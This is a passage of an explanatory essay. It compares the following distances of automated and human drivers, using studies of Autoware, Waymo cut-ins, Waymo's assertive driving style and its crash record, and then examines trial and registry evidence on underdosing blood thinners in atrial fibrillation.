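The largest possible gain in lane capacity can be calculated from the headway. If every car keeps a headway of *h* seconds, and a car of length *L* takes *L*/*v* seconds to pass a point, a lane carries 3,600/(*h* + *L*/*v*) cars an hour. With 5-metre cars at 25 m/s, the mean human headway of 1.42 seconds gives about 2,200 cars an hour, and the machine's 0.79 seconds gives about 3,600, which is 64% more. If only half the cars were automated, the gain would be about 24%. If all the cars were automated and kept to the half-speedometer rule,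 the lane would carry 19% fewer cars than it does with human drivers who ignore the rule.

These gains may not appear in real traffic. Kruber and colleagues found a correlation of −0.94 between the flow in a lane and vehicles' average shortest headway, so the busiest lanes had the shortest gaps. This is weak evidence for what machines would achieve, because drivers bunch up when a road fills, whatever gap they prefer.

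The spacing between cars also affects whether traffic flows steadily. When one car slows slightly, each car behind may slow a little more than the one ahead, until traffic further back stops. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a well-chosen headway policy guaranteed that such disturbances would die out. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* suggests that the way people vary their gaps helps to keep traffic stable. If so, a lane of machines that all held the same tight gap could lose some of its extra capacity to jams. UDV, however, thinks wider use of assisted driving may smooth the flow on motorways.

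The arithmetic does show that a longer gap has a drawback, which is greatest on busy roads. On an empty road at night, a machine that keeps a three-second gap inconveniences nobody. This is a reason to let the margin vary with traffic as well as with grip, but never below the gap the car needs to stop.

### The car that kept its distance

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published a test of Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving system. They ran it in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test town, and gave it the exact position of every other road user, so perception errors couldn't cause its failures.

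The first part of the test resembled a driving exam with 14 skills, one of which was following another vehicle as it pulled away, cruised and stopped. Autoware did this 120 times without a crash. Across these runs, its shortest headway while cruising ranged from 5.5 to 9.4 seconds, with a median of 8.5. Liu and colleagues call anything above 3 seconds ultra-conservative, so every run fell into that category.

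Yet the system failed 8 of the 14 skills, with a single collision enough to fail. It crashed in 79% of the cases where a pedestrian stepped into the road away from a crossing, and in 71% of those where an oncoming vehicle drifted into its lane. It did not try to steer out of the way in any of the 153 runs with an oncoming vehicle. When vehicles merged into a roundabout in front of it, it usually responded within 1.5 seconds but then hardly braked.

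Those percentages overstate the danger on ordinary roads, because the exam left out the easy cases. The second part corrected for this. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps in traffic that produced dangerous situations unusually often, and Liu and colleagues weighted the results to reflect normal conditions. They estimated that Autoware would crash about once every 330 miles, compared with about once every 330,000 miles for human drivers in Michigan.

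These results are weak evidence about commercial robotaxis, and Liu and colleagues note that Autoware may not match systems such as Waymo's. On the real test track, a Tesla running FSD passed all ten cases they tried, which covered two of the skills Autoware had failed. But Autoware does show that passing the following test with a large gap is little evidence of a driver's skill. At its normal speed of 8.3 m/s, a headway of 8.5 seconds is about 70 metres, and a car braking at a gentle 2 m/s² could stop in 17 metres. With that much room, even a system with slow reactions and poor brake control would pass.

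The gap also protects against only one danger, the vehicle ahead slowing down. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb 10 metres away is already inside the gap. If an oncoming car crosses the centre line, braking alone may not prevent a crash, because the other car is still approaching.

Among people, a long gap can even be a sign of weaker braking. Van Winsum found that drivers who braked less efficiently preferred to stay further back, so they seem to have matched the gap to their ability. Autoware's designers could set it to follow at any distance without making it any better at avoiding a pedestrian.

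## How other road users respond to cautious and assertive machines

The gap a car leaves ahead also affects people outside the car. It gives the driver behind more time to stop and a driver in the next lane space to move into. A designer who sizes the gap only for the machine's own reactions ignores both of them.

### The driver behind

A car with plenty of room ahead can brake gently, which lets the car behind it brake gently too. Suppose three vehicles are travelling in a line at 25 m/s when the first brakes at 8 m/s². The second is a self-driving car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes just hard enough to stop in time. The third has a surprised human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react. That driver is following either 1.42 seconds behind, the average on American highways, or 0.9 seconds behind, the gap below which Germany fines drivers.

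| Machine's own headway | Braking the machine needs | Braking needed 1.42 s behind it | Braking needed 0.9 s behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.9 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² | 3.3 m/s² |
| 2 s | 3.7 m/s² | 3.8 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² |
| 0.79 s | 5.8 m/s² | 6.0 m/s² | 8.1 m/s² |

If people can brake at 6 m/s², as in the earlier examples, both the average driver and the one who follows more closely can stop behind a machine that keeps a two-second gap to the car ahead. The machine's minimum gap under the safe-distance formula was 0.79 seconds. If it keeps that gap instead, the average driver behind it has to brake at the full 6 m/s² to stop in time, and the closer driver hits it.

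The benefit depends on the machine using the space ahead of it to brake gently. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reports that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres by Waymo and Zoox robotaxis have injured test drivers, some of whom needed months off work. Drivers behind those cars got little benefit from whatever space the cars had ahead of them.

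People may also keep a different distance behind a machine than behind a human driver. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, cite a simulator experiment in which drivers kept shorter headways behind automated cars, and another in which people driving beside closely spaced automated convoys shortened their own headways. Copying the convoys' short gaps would be dangerous because people can't react as quickly as the machines.

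Their own experiment seems to show the opposite. In it, 63 people completed four drives of about eight minutes each in a virtual-reality simulator, with automated trucks making up between 20% and 80% of the traffic. Participants spent 28.5% of their following time less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead when the share of automated trucks was lowest, and 18.1% when it was highest.

But the participants were behind trucks for 48% of their following time instead of 8%, and they kept further back from trucks than from cars. They had not become more careful. Chen and colleagues attribute the whole fall to the trucks, but by their averages the extra time behind trucks accounts for only about six of the ten percentage points. The rest may be chance, since the gaps behind each kind of vehicle didn't change significantly.

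Every truck in the simulator was automated, so the experiment can't separate the effect of automation from the effect of a 15-metre vehicle filling the view. Earlier studies on real roads found that people follow light trucks and vans more closely than they follow cars. The longer gaps in the simulator didn't reduce the rate of near-collisions, which mostly happened when someone came up fast behind a slower vehicle.

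### Cutting in ahead of a Waymo

A driver in the next lane can use up a self-driving car's safety margin by cutting in ahead of it. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) identified 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo's cars and 3,172 ahead of nearby human-driven vehicles in 25,906 short recordings that Waymo's cars made on American roads. It measured the gap at the moment the vehicle cutting in crossed into the lane.

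Vehicles cutting in left a median gap of 7.58 metres ahead of the Waymo and 9.57 metres ahead of human drivers. When the vehicle behind was doing 40 to 65 km/h, the medians were 7.51 and 9.25 metres. At 50 km/h, these are headways of 0.54 and 0.67 seconds, both shorter than German law allows a following driver.

The difference is modest. If we picked one cut-in ahead of the Waymo and one ahead of a human driver at random, the one ahead of the Waymo would be tighter about 57% of the time. But only 9.1% of gaps ahead of the Waymo were under 5 metres, compared with 14.4% ahead of human drivers. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the Waymo's reliable braking makes such gaps less likely to persist. Speed could be another reason, because cut-ins ahead of human drivers tended to happen in slower traffic, where cars bunch together, and the figures for gaps under 5 metres aren't matched for speed.

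The recordings don't show whether these drivers are exploiting the Waymo or trust it for good reason. Alhuraish and colleagues see a hint of exploitation in the speed of the newcomers, who were typically 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, against 3.8 km/h for cut-ins ahead of people. They think the drivers expected the machine to make way. But a car that is already ahead and going faster needs less room because it is pulling away, and in 91.4% of the cut-ins ahead of the Waymo, the newcomer was at least as fast as the Waymo.

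Trusting the machine would also be fairly reasonable. At the typical speeds in the study, the safe-distance formula, with the braking values used earlier, requires a gap of about 18 metres for a person who responds in one second, but only about 3.4 metres for a machine that responds in 0.2 seconds. A gap of 7.6 metres that would be rash ahead of a person may therefore be safe ahead of a machine. The Waymos also slowed slightly more than human drivers did over the next two seconds, which restored some of the gap.

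There are other reasons to treat these numbers with caution. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that the Waymo's long following distance may create the space that people move into. The counts can't show whether Waymos attract more cut-ins, because each recording contains one Waymo and many other cars. The study also reports a median of 12.1 metres for the smallest distance during a lane change ahead of a Waymo. That is larger than the median gap at entry, which should be impossible if the entry is part of the lane change.

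Before there were robotaxis to observe, some engineers argued that keeping a safe gap would lead to so many cut-ins that a car would be safer with an unsafe one. Althoff and Lösch tested this in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, using 2005 recordings of about 8,500 vehicles on an American boulevard and a highway. They treated each vehicle as if it were automated, keeping its recorded movements but assuming a reaction time of 0.3 seconds instead of 2.

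| Share too close to stop in time | Boulevard | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| People, while following | 52% | 61% |
| Machines, while following | 3% | 1% |
| People, just after someone merged ahead | 48% | 79% |
| Machines, just after someone merged ahead | 11% | 14% |

A machine could thus have driven as closely as these people did and nearly always been safe. In about a quarter of the lane changes, people merged into a gap that was already too short for a human driver to be safe, so a short gap doesn't reliably stop people from merging. But nobody on those roads in 2005 was responding to a driverless car. Althoff and Lösch can therefore show that a machine needs little room, but they can't show how people behave when they know the car behind them is driverless. They also assume that all vehicles brake equally hard, so their safe gap includes no extra room for a car in front that can brake harder.

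If the machine can brake in time, the main effect of a cut-in is a short delay. Once the machine has restored its gap, it is further back by the length of the vehicle that cut in plus the gap that vehicle keeps to the one ahead. For a typical driver at 25 m/s, that is about 1.6 seconds, so a hundred cut-ins would delay the machine by less than three minutes. A cautious machine can lose much more time at a crowded junction, where it may have to wait for everyone else to go first.

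### A car that always gives way

Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to analyse how people respond to machines that always yield in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). Alhuraish and colleagues summarise his argument as follows: everyone around such a machine does best by taking the gap, so people should exploit such machines widely as they become more common.

The reasoning can be put in numbers. Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 by crossing ahead of a car, gains nothing by waiting, and loses *C* if neither gives way. If the car gives way with probability *q*, crossing is worth

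*q* − (1 − *q*)*C*,

which is better than waiting only if *q* is greater than *C*/(1 + *C*). If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a short wait is annoying, the pedestrian should cross only when the car is at least 99.9% certain to stop. A human driver who stops 99 times in 100 isn't nearly reliable enough. With a machine that stops every time, crossing is always the better choice.

Pedestrians hold back around human drivers partly because there is a small chance that the driver is looking at a phone. A machine that removes this chance makes each encounter safer, but it also gives pedestrians less reason to wait. Each person who crosses is acting sensibly, but a crowd crossing one after another can keep the car waiting until everyone has crossed.

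In real traffic no car can always give way, because it needs distance to stop, and anyone who steps out too close will be hit even if the software is designed to yield. The theory's payoffs also leave out manners and the law. The cut-in evidence fits the theory only partly. Drivers left shorter gaps when they cut in ahead of the Waymo, but most still left it 5 metres, which they would have had little reason to do if they were certain it would brake.

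Alhuraish and colleagues make two suggestions that are in tension. They advise designers to add at least 2 metres of room beside traffic that might cut in, although they concede that a long gap may let people in. They also ask whether machines should vary their behaviour a little, so that people can't count on them. In the example, a machine would have to refuse to yield in more than one of every 1,000 encounters to deter anyone, and some of those refusals would end in collisions. It would be safer for the machine to edge forward while remaining ready to stop, roughly as assertive human drivers do, so that it looks less willing to yield than it is.

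### Waymo's change of style

Waymo's cars were long known for being too polite. One regular passenger in San Francisco was stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, describes how that changed. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", and that it needed to do so to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. He said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

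A few months earlier, his colleague David Margines had given the San Francisco Chronicle another reason, according to SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025). He said that an assertive driver is more predictable because they do what other people on the road expect. He also said that Waymo's data showed the change had made the cars safer, though SFist had not seen the data.

Margines and Millard-Ball mean different things by predictability, which is why Margines's reason looks like the opposite of Millard-Ball's worry about it. A car that waits at a junction long after a person would have gone is hard to predict from moment to moment, even if everyone knows that it will eventually give way. Assertive driving could make the car's next move easier to predict while making it less certain that the car will give way.

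Some people disliked the result. Marc Schreiber told Bindley that a Waymo caught him off guard by starting to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it on a crossing. A driver watched two Waymos change lanes together in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone do that. The passenger who had once been stuck behind the furniture was happier and now took Waymos downtown, but she said they sometimes passed other cars closely enough to startle her.

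A machine with fast reactions may be able to pull away safely the moment a pedestrian is clear of its bumper. But the pedestrian can't see how fast it reacts, and judges it by what a human driver could do. A human driver waits an extra second partly to show pedestrians that they have been seen. Designers who calculated the margin from the car's own error would drop that second as unnecessary.

People also still complain about timid driving. In Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), one reader described Waymos that freeze or overreact to minor obstacles and cause traffic jams. A month later, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarised a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. These are anecdotes, and without counts we can't tell which problem is more common. They are consistent with cars leaving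 too much room in some situations and too little in others.

### Smaller margins and broken rules

A car that passes closer to other cars or sets off sooner reduces its discretionary margin. It moves from 3 or 4 towards 1 on the scale from the beginning, and may still be legal. Some of the behaviour people described as assertive went below 1. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it. SFist notes that rolling forward before a pedestrian has fully left the crossing is also technically illegal, although most drivers do it.

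Ludwick's own example falls in between. Drivers must not cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic, but a car stuck behind a parked delivery lorry can't obey both rules. Waymo's cars now cross the line, as a person would. Someone at the company had to decide which rule the cars should break, which is a different kind of decision from choosing a following distance.

When an American school bus stops with its red lights flashing, drivers have to stop and stay stopped. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating after a media report that a Waymo had failed to do so, according to Michigan Public (2025). In December Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles. The public record doesn't establish that excessive assertiveness caused the failure.

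NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* traces the defect to software that Waymo released from 20 August 2025 and replaced on 5 November. SFist had already described the new driving style in early June. A later release could have made the cars even more assertive, so the dates don't rule out a connection between the driving style and the defect, but they don't particularly support one either. According to the report, none of the cars hit anyone while passing a bus.

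The new software didn't end the problem. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had been adequate, and said that most incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) gives counts from schools of 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and Waymo's reply that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, is still determining the probable cause of the Austin incidents.

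Extra caution sometimes makes up for not knowing the rule, because a driver who gives a strange situation plenty of room needs to understand much less of it. Californian police slow freeway traffic by weaving a patrol car across all the lanes with its lights on, and a Waymo tried to drive past one of these rolling roadblocks. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, recalls that his first roadblock confused him but he hung back anyway. In November 2026 California banned Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways, citing this incident and others around closed lanes and roadworks, and Waymo then suspended freeway driving across the country.

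### The safety record

Despite these failures, Waymo's crash record is very good. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares them with the average human driver on surface streets in the same areas, adjusting for which parts of each city its cars use most. By that measure, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, regardless of fault.

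In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, did its own analysis of crash reports from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that a person would normally have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers in the same places and years. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

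Both comparisons include all drivers, even those who are drunk, tired or texting, so they set a lower standard than the careful and competent driver of British law. Waymo says it can't easily calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It also hasn't driven enough miles to support statistically firm conclusions about deaths alone.

The improvement is smallest in rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars were in 88 rear-end crashes involving an injury, 48% fewer than the 169 expected at the human rate. The reduction was 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections. As a result, rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected for human drivers.

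In a rear-end crash, following distance matters most directly to the vehicle behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used federal reports from 2021 to 2024 to compare how often driverless vehicles hit the vehicle ahead with how often they were hit from behind. In the more serious rear-end crashes, they hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them, a ratio of 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). Among human drivers, the ratio is 1.000, or one striking vehicle for every vehicle struck.

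Applying Jang's ratio to Waymo's 88 crashes gives only a rough split, because Jang covers several companies, earlier years and a different set of crashes.

| Rear-end crashes with an injury | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| The car hits the vehicle ahead | 84.5 | 9.5 |
| Another vehicle hits the car | 84.5 | 78.5 |

On these figures, Waymo's cars run into other vehicles 89% less often than people do, but other vehicles run into Waymo's cars only 7% less often than they run into cars driven by people. Waymo's long following gaps and fast reactions seem to protect vehicles ahead of the Waymo but do little to protect it from vehicles behind.

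Jang warns that the ratio would make driverless cars look better than they are if abrupt braking made other drivers hit them more often. He sees no sign of this in the data, because driverless vehicles were stationary at impact in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven ones. This is weak evidence, since a car hit while braking hard is still moving. Waymo's mileage allows a better check. Even if other vehicles had hit Waymo's cars in all 88 crashes, that would be only 4% above the 84.5 expected for human drivers. So if abrupt braking does cause some of these crashes, something else about the cars prevents nearly as many.

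### Crash rates before and after the change

Jang's and IIHS's data end in 2024, before anyone reported the new driving style. Waymo's totals include the years before and after the change, but Waymo doesn't publish a comparison of the two periods. It combines the miles driven by all its software versions because smaller samples give weaker statistics, and it says shorter periods will be worth studying once its cars have driven more miles.

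Even a large recent change may barely affect a running total. Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 220 million miles through March 2026. Three months and 51 million miles later, the figure was still 82%. If Waymo's injury-crash rate had doubled in those three months, the cumulative reduction would have fallen only to 79%.

Subtracting older figures from the latest totals gives a rough before-and-after rate. The older figures, which Waymo uses to explain its statistics, seem to run up to about spring 2025 and show 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles. The latest totals imply about 80 such crashes in 271.3 million miles.

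| | Miles | Airbag crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about spring 2025 | 71.1 million | 34 | 0.48 |
| From then to June 2026 | 200.2 million | about 46 | 0.23 |

The rate roughly halved, which is more than chance would easily explain, while the expected rate for human drivers stayed near 1.6. This fits Margines's claim that the assertive cars are safer, and it makes a large rise in serious crashes unlikely. But during the same period Waymo also rewrote much of its other software, expanded in some cities and started in others. Assertive driving could have prevented crashes, or it could have caused a few while better detection of other vehicles prevented many more. The driving style also didn't change all at once, and Waymo hasn't said when each city got which behaviour.

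To separate the effects, Waymo would have to randomly assign cars to cautious or assertive settings in the same city during the same weeks. It would also have to count events that don't appear in crash reports, such as following drivers braking hard and pedestrians jumping back.

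## Whether cautious dosing protects patients

Medical researchers have randomly assigned thousands of patients to a full or half dose of a blood thinner, an experiment Waymo hasn't run with cautious and assertive driving. Lowering the dose makes a bleed less likely but a stroke more likely, a tradeoff that a driver doesn't face when dropping back from the car ahead.

### Two risks that pull in opposite directions

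As the dose of a blood thinner increases, the risk of a stroke falls, steeply at first and then more gradually, while the risk of a serious bleed rises. The combined risk falls at first and then rises. The best dose is where the combined risk is lowest, and a slightly lower dose would do as much harm through strokes as it prevented through bleeds.

Suppose that, out of 100 patients a year, 2/*d* have a stroke and 2*d* have a serious bleed, where *d* is the dose as a share of the labelled one. (These curves are invented.) If a stroke and a bleed are equally bad, the labelled dose is the best one:

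| Dose | Strokes | Bleeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 25% | 8.0 | 0.5 | 8.5 |

The harm curve is nearly flat around its lowest point, so a small cut in the dose does little harm, but the harm grows quickly with larger cuts. Someone who counts each bleed as *k* times as bad as a stroke will prefer 1/√*k* of the labelled dose, which is 71% if *k* is 2 and half if *k* is 4. But pills come in only a few strengths, and if the choice is between a full and a half dose, this person will choose the half dose whenever *k* is above 2.

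Doctors may give bleeds too much weight because they expect more blame for a bleed than for a stroke. That fear lowers the dose they choose even if they know exactly how the risk of each changes with dose.

### When the label allows a lower dose

Four newer blood thinners are in common use for atrial fibrillation, and each has its own rules for a reduced dose. *The Importance of Appropriate Dosing of Nonvitamin K Antagonist Oral Anticoagulants* sets out the European ones, which are slightly simplified here:

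| Drug | Full dose | Reduced dose | Who gets the reduced dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apixaban | 5 mg twice a day | 2.5 mg twice a day | patients with two of the three criteria (age 80 or over, 60 kg or less, high creatinine), or with very weak kidneys |
| Dabigatran | 150 mg twice a day | 110 mg twice a day | patients aged 80 or over; optional from 75 or with moderately weak kidneys |
| Edoxaban | 60 mg once a day | 30 mg once a day | patients with weak kidneys, a weight of 60 kg or less, or certain other medicines |
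| Rivaroxaban | 20 mg once a day | 15 mg once a day | patients with weak kidneys |

The 82-year-old described at the start should get the full dose of apixaban because he meets only the age criterion for reducing it. If his kidneys work well and he takes no other medicines, the full dose is also right for edoxaban or rivaroxaban, but he should get the reduced dose of dabigatran. The rules also vary between countries. *Current Real‐World Status of Off‐Label Under‐ and Over‐Dose of Direct Oral Anticoagulants*, by Kino, Nogami and colleagues (2025), gives 15 mg as the standard dose of rivaroxaban in Japan. That dose would be too low for many Europeans.

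Underdosing means giving less than the label recommends for that patient. Drivers can leave more than the minimum gap and still follow the traffic rule, but a drug label sets the dose itself, so a doctor who gives less as a safety margin against bleeding is departing from the rule.

Many doctors prescribe direct oral anticoagulants at doses below those on the label. The share of patients on too low a dose was 9% in an American registry, 21% in Heidelberg, 24% in a Jordanian study and 31% in Korean insurance records. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of off-label underdosed direct oral anticoagulants* (Mongkhon, Singkham and colleagues, 2025) links the practice in Asia to patients' tendency to bleed on these drugs.

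Doctors often underdose patients deliberately, but overdosing is more often an accident. In a Japanese registry of patients who had a procedure to correct their heart rhythm, Kino and colleagues found that underdosed patients were older and lighter than those on the standard dose. Overdosed patients had no particular profile, and their doctors had most likely overlooked a dosing criterion. A program that checked prescriptions against the label could correct both, but only the underdosing is a safety margin that someone chose to add.

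### What patients' records show

If underdosing worked as doctors hope, underdosed patients would bleed less. Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, have tested this using patients' records. *Off-Label Underdosing or Overdosing of Non-vitamin K Antagonist Oral Anticoagulants* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) pooled 15 studies with about 124,000 patients. *Effectiveness and Safety of Under or Over-dosing of Direct Oral Anticoagulants* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) pooled ten studies with 148,909 patients, and *Clinical consequences of off label reduced dosing* (2023) pooled seven with 80,725.

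The table gives the risk for underdosed patients relative to patients on the labelled dose, with 95% confidence intervals. A figure of 1.09 means the event was 9% more common among underdosed patients. An embolism is a clot that blocks a blood vessel elsewhere in the body.

| | Stroke or embolism | Bleeding | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 1.09 (1.02–1.16) | 0.97 (0.89–1.05) | 1.29 (1.10–1.52) |
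| Shen and colleagues | 1.01 (0.93–1.09) | 0.98 (0.77–1.19) | 1.37 (1.01–1.73) |
| *Clinical consequences of off label reduced dosing* | 1.04 (0.83–1.29) | 1.10 (0.95–1.29) | 1.22 (0.81–1.84) |

None of the three found that underdosed patients bled less. Wu and colleagues found slightly more strokes and embolisms and considerably more deaths in these patients, and stress that following the label is important. Shen and colleagues found no clear difference except in deaths, and conclude that a reduced dose might be safe and effective, especially in Asian patients. A fourth meta-analysis, *Effect of non‐recommended doses versus recommended doses of direct oral anticoagulants* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), found 29% more strokes and embolisms and 37% more deaths.

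Eight of the ten studies that Shen and colleagues pooled are also among the 15 that Wu and colleagues used, so the conflicting results don't come from independent bodies of evidence. They also combined the stroke results differently. Wu and colleagues assumed that underdosing has the same effect in every study, which gives a narrower confidence interval, while Shen and colleagues allowed the effect to vary.

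Even if Wu and colleagues are right about strokes, the effect is small. In a large trial of edoxaban, 1.56% of patients on the full regimen had a stroke or embolism each year. A 9% increase in that rate would mean about one extra case a year for every 700 patients.

Strokes that rare can't explain most of the extra deaths. If 4 in 100 patients on the full dose die each year, 29% more deaths would mean an extra 1.16 deaths per 100 patients, compared with 0.14 extra strokes and embolisms. Even if all of those were fatal, they would explain only about an eighth of the extra deaths.

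### Frail patients get the lower dose

The most likely explanation for many of the deaths is *confounding by indication*, a bias that arises when the reason for choosing a treatment also affects the outcome. Doctors give the lower dose to patients who seem frail, and frail patients are more likely to die whatever dose they take.

In *Apixaban outcomes in atrial fibrillation patients with a single-dose reduction criterion*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025) followed 1,944 Koreans for about a year. Like the 82-year-old, each met exactly one of apixaban's three criteria for a reduced dose and so should have had the full dose, but 51% got the half dose. Those patients were on average 3.5 years older than the patients on the full dose, and 15% of them had chronic kidney disease, compared with 7% of the full-dose group.

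| Events in one year | Full dose (947 patients) | Half dose (997 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke or embolism | 8 | 7 |
| Major bleeding | 5 | 10 |
| Death from heart or blood-vessel disease | 2 | 2 |
| Death from any other cause | 3 | 15 |

Almost all the extra deaths had causes other than heart or blood-vessel disease, and a weaker blood thinner seems unlikely to have caused many of them. Lee and colleagues then weighted the patients so that the two groups matched in age, illnesses and medicines. The death rate on the half dose was still 2.6 times as high, but there were so few deaths that this could be due to chance. Weighting can only balance what doctors wrote down, and a doctor who sees that a patient is unsteady may lower the dose without recording why.

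More bleeding on a lower dose is another warning sign. *Clinical impact of inappropriate DOAC dosing in atrial fibrillation* found that underdosed patients in Heidelberg had 94% more major bleeds than patients on the correct dose. A lower dose of a blood thinner shouldn't cause more bleeding, so these patients were probably more likely to bleed in the first place. *Apixaban Dose in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation and Acute Coronary Syndrome* found a similar pattern in a trial of patients with recent heart trouble. Patients on a reduced dose did worse than those correctly given the standard dose, whether or not they met the criteria for a reduced dose.

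Confounding can also hide a real benefit. Suppose a half dose cuts bleeding by 36%, but doctors give it to people who would otherwise bleed 50% more than average. The relative risk in the records would then be 0.64 × 1.5 = 0.96, almost exactly what Wu and colleagues found. Kino and colleagues found that underdosed patients had higher risk scores for both strokes and bleeds, so confounding may also explain some of their extra strokes.

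Studies that find no difference may be too small to detect one. In *Clinical Features and Impact on One Year Prognosis of Prescribing Low Doses*, Alayyat, Zaqqa and colleagues (2023) compared 210 underdosed patients in Jordan with 672 on the standard dose. Strokes or embolisms affected 3.8% of the underdosed patients and 3.6% of the others. But the researchers calculated that they needed at least 601 patients in each group, and their result is compatible with a rate among underdosed patients anywhere from about half to nearly three times the rate on the standard dose.

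The estimates for apixaban are especially uncertain. One American analysis of insurance records found 4.9 times as many strokes and embolisms among underdosed patients, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 18. Lee and colleagues' weighted estimate was 0.67, with an interval from 0.28 to 1.59.

An AI system trained on such records could go wrong in either direction. If it learned to copy prescriptions, it would give half doses to people who seem frail. If it learned how survival varies with dose, it might conclude that half doses kill people and give every frail patient the full dose. More records wouldn't help, because they would contain the same bias.

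### When chance picks the dose

Random assignment removes this bias, because a patient's frailty can't influence which dose they get. The large edoxaban trial, ENGAGE AF-TIMI 48, assigned patients to warfarin, an older blood thinner, or to one of two edoxaban regimens, 60 mg or 30 mg a day. In both regimens, patients who met the criteria for a reduction took half the dose. *Randomized, Double-Blind Comparison of Half-Dose Versus Full-Dose Edoxaban in 14,014 Patients* (2021) compares the two regimens.

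| Per 1,000 patients a year | Full regimen | Half regimen |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke or embolism | 15.6 | 20.4 |
| Stroke, embolism, major bleed or death | 80.1 | 72.6 |

The half regimen came with about five more strokes and embolisms per 1,000 patients a year, but also with significantly fewer bleeds, a difference that had not appeared in the patients' records. It did better when every stroke, major bleed and death counted equally, but the two regimens did about equally well when the count included only disabling strokes, life-threatening bleeds and deaths.

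Cautious doctors and their critics are both right, because a lower dose causes less bleeding but more strokes. Which dose is better overall depends on how bad each harm is. Regulators decided against the half regimen because patients on it had 41% more strokes caused by clots than patients on warfarin, even though they bled less and fewer of them died.

The lower dose can also be better for some patients even when a trial's average doesn't show it. Zimerman, Braunwald and colleagues (2024), in *Dose Reduction of Edoxaban in Patients 80 Years and Older*, looked at 1,138 people in the trial who were at least 80 but met none of edoxaban's criteria for a reduction, so their labelled dose was 60 mg. Those given 60 mg had 57% more major bleeds than those given 30 mg, with no significant difference in strokes or deaths.

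Drug levels in the blood may explain why. Just before the next pill was due, the typical level was 34.6 nanograms per millilitre in people under 80 on the full dose. In people over 80, it was 46.6 on the full dose and 25.4 on the half dose. Older people also respond more strongly to the same amount. Zimerman and colleagues estimate that 30 mg thins the blood of an 82-year-old about as much as 60 mg thins that of a 67-year-old.

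The doctors' habit may have been better for these patients than the rule. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Zimerman and colleagues chose the age group after the trial ended, and the group was too small to rule out a moderate increase in strokes. Two of them also worked for the company that makes edoxaban. The result may not apply to other blood thinners. *Stroke Prevention With Oral Anticoagulants in High-Risk Atrial Fibrillation* reports that dabigatran and rivaroxaban become less safe relative to warfarin as patients age, but apixaban and edoxaban do not.

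Two more trials suggest that lower doses suit some high-risk patients. *Pharmacokinetics of Edoxaban 15 mg in Very Elderly Patients* describes one in Japan, which gave either 15 mg of edoxaban or a placebo to people aged 80 or over who couldn't take a standard blood thinner. The annual rate of strokes and embolisms was 2.3% with edoxaban and 6.7% with the placebo, while the rate of major bleeds was 3.3% with edoxaban and 1.8% with the placebo. Japan and some other Asian countries then approved the 15 mg dose for very old patients at risk of bleeding.

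The other trial, ENRICH-AF, tested edoxaban in people who had already had a bleed inside the skull. In an interview with HCPLive (2026), the investigator Ashkan Shoamanesh said that all the excess major bleeding was in patients who met the criteria for 60 mg, and that the standard dose may be too high for such people. But patients were assigned to 60 mg or 30 mg by those criteria rather than at random, so the two groups differed in more than their dose.

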